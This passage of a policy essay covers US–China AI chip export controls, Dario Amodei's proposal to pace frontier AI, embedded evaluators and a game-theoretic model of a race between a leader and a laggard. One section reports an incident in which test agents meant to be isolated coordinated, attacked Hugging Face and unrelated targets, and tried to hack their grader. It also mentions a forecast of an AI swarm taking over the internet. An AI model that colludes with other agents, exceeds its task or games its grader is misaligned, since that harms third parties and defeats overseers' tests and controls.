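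Delay also changes how much pressure the controls put on China. The market research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market for AI servers to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, The Korea Times reports. The drop could mean that China needs American chips less, but the controls themselves keep many of those chips out. The figure also leaves out servers abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies got two-fifths of their AI computing power through the foreign data centers covered by the November rule. American pressure may therefore be strongest on rented chips.

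How quickly this pressure fades depends on Chinese demand as much as on Chinese chip production. If Chinese labs want 100 units of computing power and have 40, lifting the controls could give them another 60. If their own supply doubled to 80 and demand stayed the same, they could gain only 20. If demand also doubled, they could gain 120. AI labs have wanted more computing power every year, so an offer to lift the controls may stay valuable even as Chinese production grows.

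### Two objections to bargaining with chips

Some critics would never trade the controls for promises about safety. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer (2026) argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024, and that a broad bargain to ease the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks the two countries can discuss extreme risks without one, because China is investing more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. But Goldstein and Salib want their deal to secure an agreement to slow down, which is much harder than sharing concerns about a danger.

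Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks the current relaxation may sacrifice a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. Former White House official Matt Pottinger warned Congress that selling China the H200 would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization," Esposito and Sergi report. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any AI arms control deal. These objections are strongest against selling chips for money or goodwill. The United States got little for the H200, which China didn't even want, according to The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025). Trading chips for verified limits would get more in return, though Pottinger's concern would still apply if China used the chips for military work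 that the limits didn't cover.

Other critics think the controls make agreement less likely. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that dependence on foreign resources motivates China's drive for AI, and that tighter restrictions strengthen this drive by deepening the dependence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the competition for slowing progress toward an international safety framework. alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Goldstein and Salib that China is more likely to accept an equal ceiling than a subordinate position. But he disagrees with them about the controls, which he thinks weaken China's incentive to avoid military aggression.

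MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the AI talks. They want a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated deal, and blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on political issues. Their approach would protect talks about accidents and hacking, which have continued despite the November rule. It would also leave Washington with little to offer if it ever wanted a limit on AI development.

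The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favors narrow talks while keeping up the pressure, but doubts that China will accept agreements that constrain its AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements of this kind only after the Cuban missile crisis, and Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. If so, tighter controls might keep China in talks without producing the slowdown that Goldstein and Salib want.

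China can apply pressure too. It can restrict rare earths, and the American AI boom relies on many data center components from China, as Kyle Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Soviets could answer NATO's missiles with more missiles, but they couldn't disrupt the supplies NATO needed to build its missiles.

The Soviet precedent may discourage Beijing from making an AI deal. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination after the Cuban crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." If Americans present the 1987 treaty as proof that pressure broke the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders will have good reason to avoid anything that resembles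 it.

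## Amodei's plan to slow down and keep the lead

Goldstein and Salib would offer China relief from chip controls in return for a mutual slowdown. One of the calls for restraint they were answering was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on September 12, 2026. Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. But he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips away from China, so that American companies could slow down without falling behind. In its May paper, Anthropic had asked for similar controls but not for a slowdown. Amodei is therefore trying to combine a race-to-lead roadmap with a coordination roadmap. His success depends on how long the American lead is and on what China does while American companies slow down.

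### What changed over the summer

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when activists first proposed one in 2023. Models then couldn't act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He changed his mind partly because AI began to advance much faster from about the summer of 2026. He attributes this mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He worries that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

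The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Amodei stresses that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack their grader. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his own judgment, but he notes that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his.

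Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without stopping training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

### Evaluators, democracies and then China

Amodei's first step is for each leading company to embed a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, with employee-like access. They would report incidents and examine both the company's training process and its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

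Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Agreeing to slow down together may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's help. Last, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says the steps needn't happen in strict order. The first two steps resemble Plan B, in which the United States builds a lead and uses it to improve safety, except that companies would do much of the work.

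The evaluators matter most for an eventual agreement, because a company can hide a training run from its rivals much more easily than from people working inside it. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the columnist Aditya Sinha objects that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas these evaluators would work under contract with the company, which would keep a "narrow" power to redact their findings. He also cites a complaint by the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Beijing would object even more strongly on the same grounds. Evaluators could reassure a rival government only if someone other than the company chose them.

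### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei would have American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he argues that if the companies slow by more than their lead over the Chinese Communist Party, projects associated with the party will pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are avoiding and perhaps dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

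A longer lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown. To extend the lead, Amodei wants Washington to block sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wants action against unauthorized distillation and stronger security at AI companies. Aschenbrenner or Anthropic had already asked for most of these measures.

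Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. He told CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign the biological weapons ban. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so a full pause seems a remote possibility.

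The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT arms control talks. Sinha replies that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, but nobody outside a data center can tell whether an AI model inside is training its own successor. Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on inputs such as computing power.

An evaluator inside the company could see much more than a satellite could, including how much of the company's computing power goes to AI research and how much of that research AI agents do without supervision. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and their colleagues suggest a different rule that might be easier to check. They would define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky and encourage any company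 that crossed one to move resources to safer work. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but they want to develop verification technology now so that the choice is available later.

A speed limit would be harder for Beijing to accept than SALT I was for Moscow, however much inspectors could see. The United States and the Soviet Union were about even in launchers when they signed SALT I, whereas an equal speed limit on AI would preserve the American lead, since both countries would advance at the same rate. Sinha similarly argues that requiring a certificate for each new ability would freeze the ranking of companies on the day the rule took effect.

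### Support from rivals and anger from governments

Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with him. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of them named a rate, and Sinha observes that their endorsements required them to give up nothing.

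Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with AI companies. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it did not limit how fast companies may advance.

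Officials in Beijing reacted far more to the chip measures than to the slowdown. The Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

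Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the most substantial criticism. He told the Global Times that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain a great deal from a rule that hurt those competitors.

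The two governments still announced their dialogue and incident channel 11 days after Guo spoke. Amodei praised the channel in November and restated his third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls." That month Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, as he had asked, though officials had their own reasons. By December Congress was preparing to restrict chipmaking machines as well, so the measures that extend the lead were becoming law while the slowdown remained voluntary.

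In his second essay, Amodei proposes a federal law to change that. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regards these as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws.

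Zvi also criticizes the theory behind Anthropic's strategy, that a leading company can get its competitors to adopt safer habits. He thinks the strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate." Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If so, a country that stays ahead to set the rules will also speed up the field.

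### A race between a leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues provide a way to test whether a leader can slow down while its rival doesn't. Most of the team is from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, or the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

In their model, two countries each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A pause is temporary and makes the country's system completely safe, and a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, so this pause is closer to Amodei's slowdown than to MIRI's halt. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, with ruinous results for both countries. The team chose that figure after looking at surveys of researchers.

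The result depends on four numbers. The first is the capability gap, which is zero when the countries are level. The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The third is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. The harm can be greater than 1. The fourth is technological uncertainty, or doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence and whether anyone can. The higher it is, the less a given capability gap improves the leader's odds.

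These numbers determine which of four situations the countries end up in. In "Safe Harmony," both pause. In "Trust," each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. In "Preemption," both race. In "Subversion," the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

In the model, if both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/uncertainty)). Racing against a country that pauses shifts the gap by 0.15 in the racer's favor. Suppose the gap is 0.3, uncertainty is 0.1, the winner takes everything, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If both pause, the leader wins 95 percent of the time. If only the laggard races, the gap shrinks to 0.15 and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 5 to 18 percent.

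A country that wins by racing can expect a payoff of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, and the loser can expect −0.30. The table combines these values with the chances of winning and lists the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.10 |
| **Leader races** | 0.54 / −0.29 | 0.51 / −0.26 |

The leader does better by pausing whether or not the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only add danger. The laggard always does better by racing, which doubles its payoff from 0.05 to 0.10 if the leader pauses. These numbers therefore produce Subversion.

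### What chip limits would change

Sinha calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document." In his reading, its plan assumes that the laggard won't stop and relies on export controls to keep the laggard from overtaking the leader. He objects that, in the model, the laggard stops when it takes the danger more seriously, and restricting its chip supply doesn't make it do that.

The formula supports him. If tighter controls doubled the gap to 0.6, the laggard's payoff would be about 0.006 from racing and 0.002 from pausing. It would still race, because a country with almost no chance of winning safely has little to lose by racing. For the laggard to pause, the cost of losing control would have to be about 3.9 times the value of winning at a gap of 0.3, and about 4.2 times at 0.6.

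But at the larger gap, the laggard's chance of winning falls from 18 percent to 1 percent, and its chance of winning and then losing control of its system falls from nearly 3 percent to less than 0.2 percent. A supporter of Amodei's plan could accept everything Sinha says and still want the controls, because they would make the laggard's wish to race much less dangerous.

This defense is weaker outside the model, because the race in the model ends as soon as one country wins. Roussel and colleagues point out that a real loser might keep building its own system, which would add to the risk. It might also attack the leader's data centers, as Katzke and Futerman fear. Amodei's lead also has to last through the slowdown, so the controls would have to keep working until it ends.

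Other measures could reduce the laggard's wish to race. If the loser kept half the value of winning, the laggard would get 0.52 by pausing and 0.51 by racing, so a believable promise to share the benefits would be just enough to make pausing the better choice. Statements such as Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" have the opposite effect. Evidence of danger could also help, but Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, published a warning about AI in the hands of "hostile forces." That fear of another country's victory would make China race harder. Detailed reports about agents that escaped their own developers might direct some of that concern to the technology itself.

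The model also gives some support to Goldstein and Salib, who expect an agreement to require rough parity. With the same cost and no gap, each country gets 0.50 if both pause and only 0.45 if it races alone, so a mutual pause can hold if they trust each other. But reaching parity could be dangerous, because at any gap between about 0.03 and 0.17 the laggard is close enough to threaten the leader, and both countries would race. A government that lifted chip controls to reach parity would have to pass through that range, so it would need the limits on AI in place before China had caught up very far.

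These figures are more reliable for the direction of each effect than for its size, because nobody knows how to convert real chips and models into a gap of 0.3. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode about the essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred pacing to a pause.

### How much time the lead would buy

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. Chinese labs do this partly through distillation. They can also copy methods that American labs have already proved, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

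The shorter estimate comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that compares the release dates of models with similar abilities. It finds an average gap of about seven months. ChinaTalk's author would add two more months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The longer estimate starts from computing power. IFP puts the top American labs' supply at about 16 times that of the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The past relationship between computing power and AI abilities suggests that this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about half of that lead through distillation. The evidence for this is scarce and includes DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that followers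 recover somewhat more than half when all their ways of catching up are combined.

Going by these numbers, limiting American labs' computing power would probably shrink their lead less than it seems. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it adds a little over three months. American labs that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of their unaided lead. The article concludes that restrictions of this kind would use up a good part of the American lead but probably wouldn't end it.

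It also considers making companies hold new models back for safety tests before release. An extra six months' delay would deprive Chinese labs of roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might hold steady or even grow. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. But the delay wouldn't slow research inside the companies. Amodei is mainly worried about AI that helps build its successor, and a model can do that without being released.

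The American lead appears too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If China kept up its speed, the slowdown could gain only as many months as the United States was ahead, or 6 to 9 by ChinaTalk's figures. MIRI similarly estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

But if Chinese labs always close about half of the gap by following American ones, the lead that the United States can use up is the 13 to 14 months it would have if they didn't follow. If American industry moved at half speed, it would lose half a month of that lead every month. China would draw level after about 27 months, when American models would be about 13 months behind where they would otherwise have been. That delay just reaches the low end of what Amodei wants, without any help from Beijing. The result supports ChinaTalk's view that the United States could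 regulate on its own, though the calculation assumes that Chinese labs wouldn't get better at original research once there was less to copy.

Measures against distillation could lengthen the visible lead. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. A gray market in China resells access to Anthropic's models through foreign proxies, and hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the tools it uses. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have gained the most from following the leading labs in programming with tools, which is also the skill most useful for building the next model.

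A slowdown on this schedule would end with the two countries about level. Anthropic expects negotiations to go best when the American lead is large, so by its reasoning Washington should approach Beijing early in the slowdown. Goldstein and Salib think China will sign an agreement only if it can expect rough parity, and a slowdown that used up the American lead would give it reason to expect that. Beijing could also wait, since it would get closer to parity each month without promising anything.
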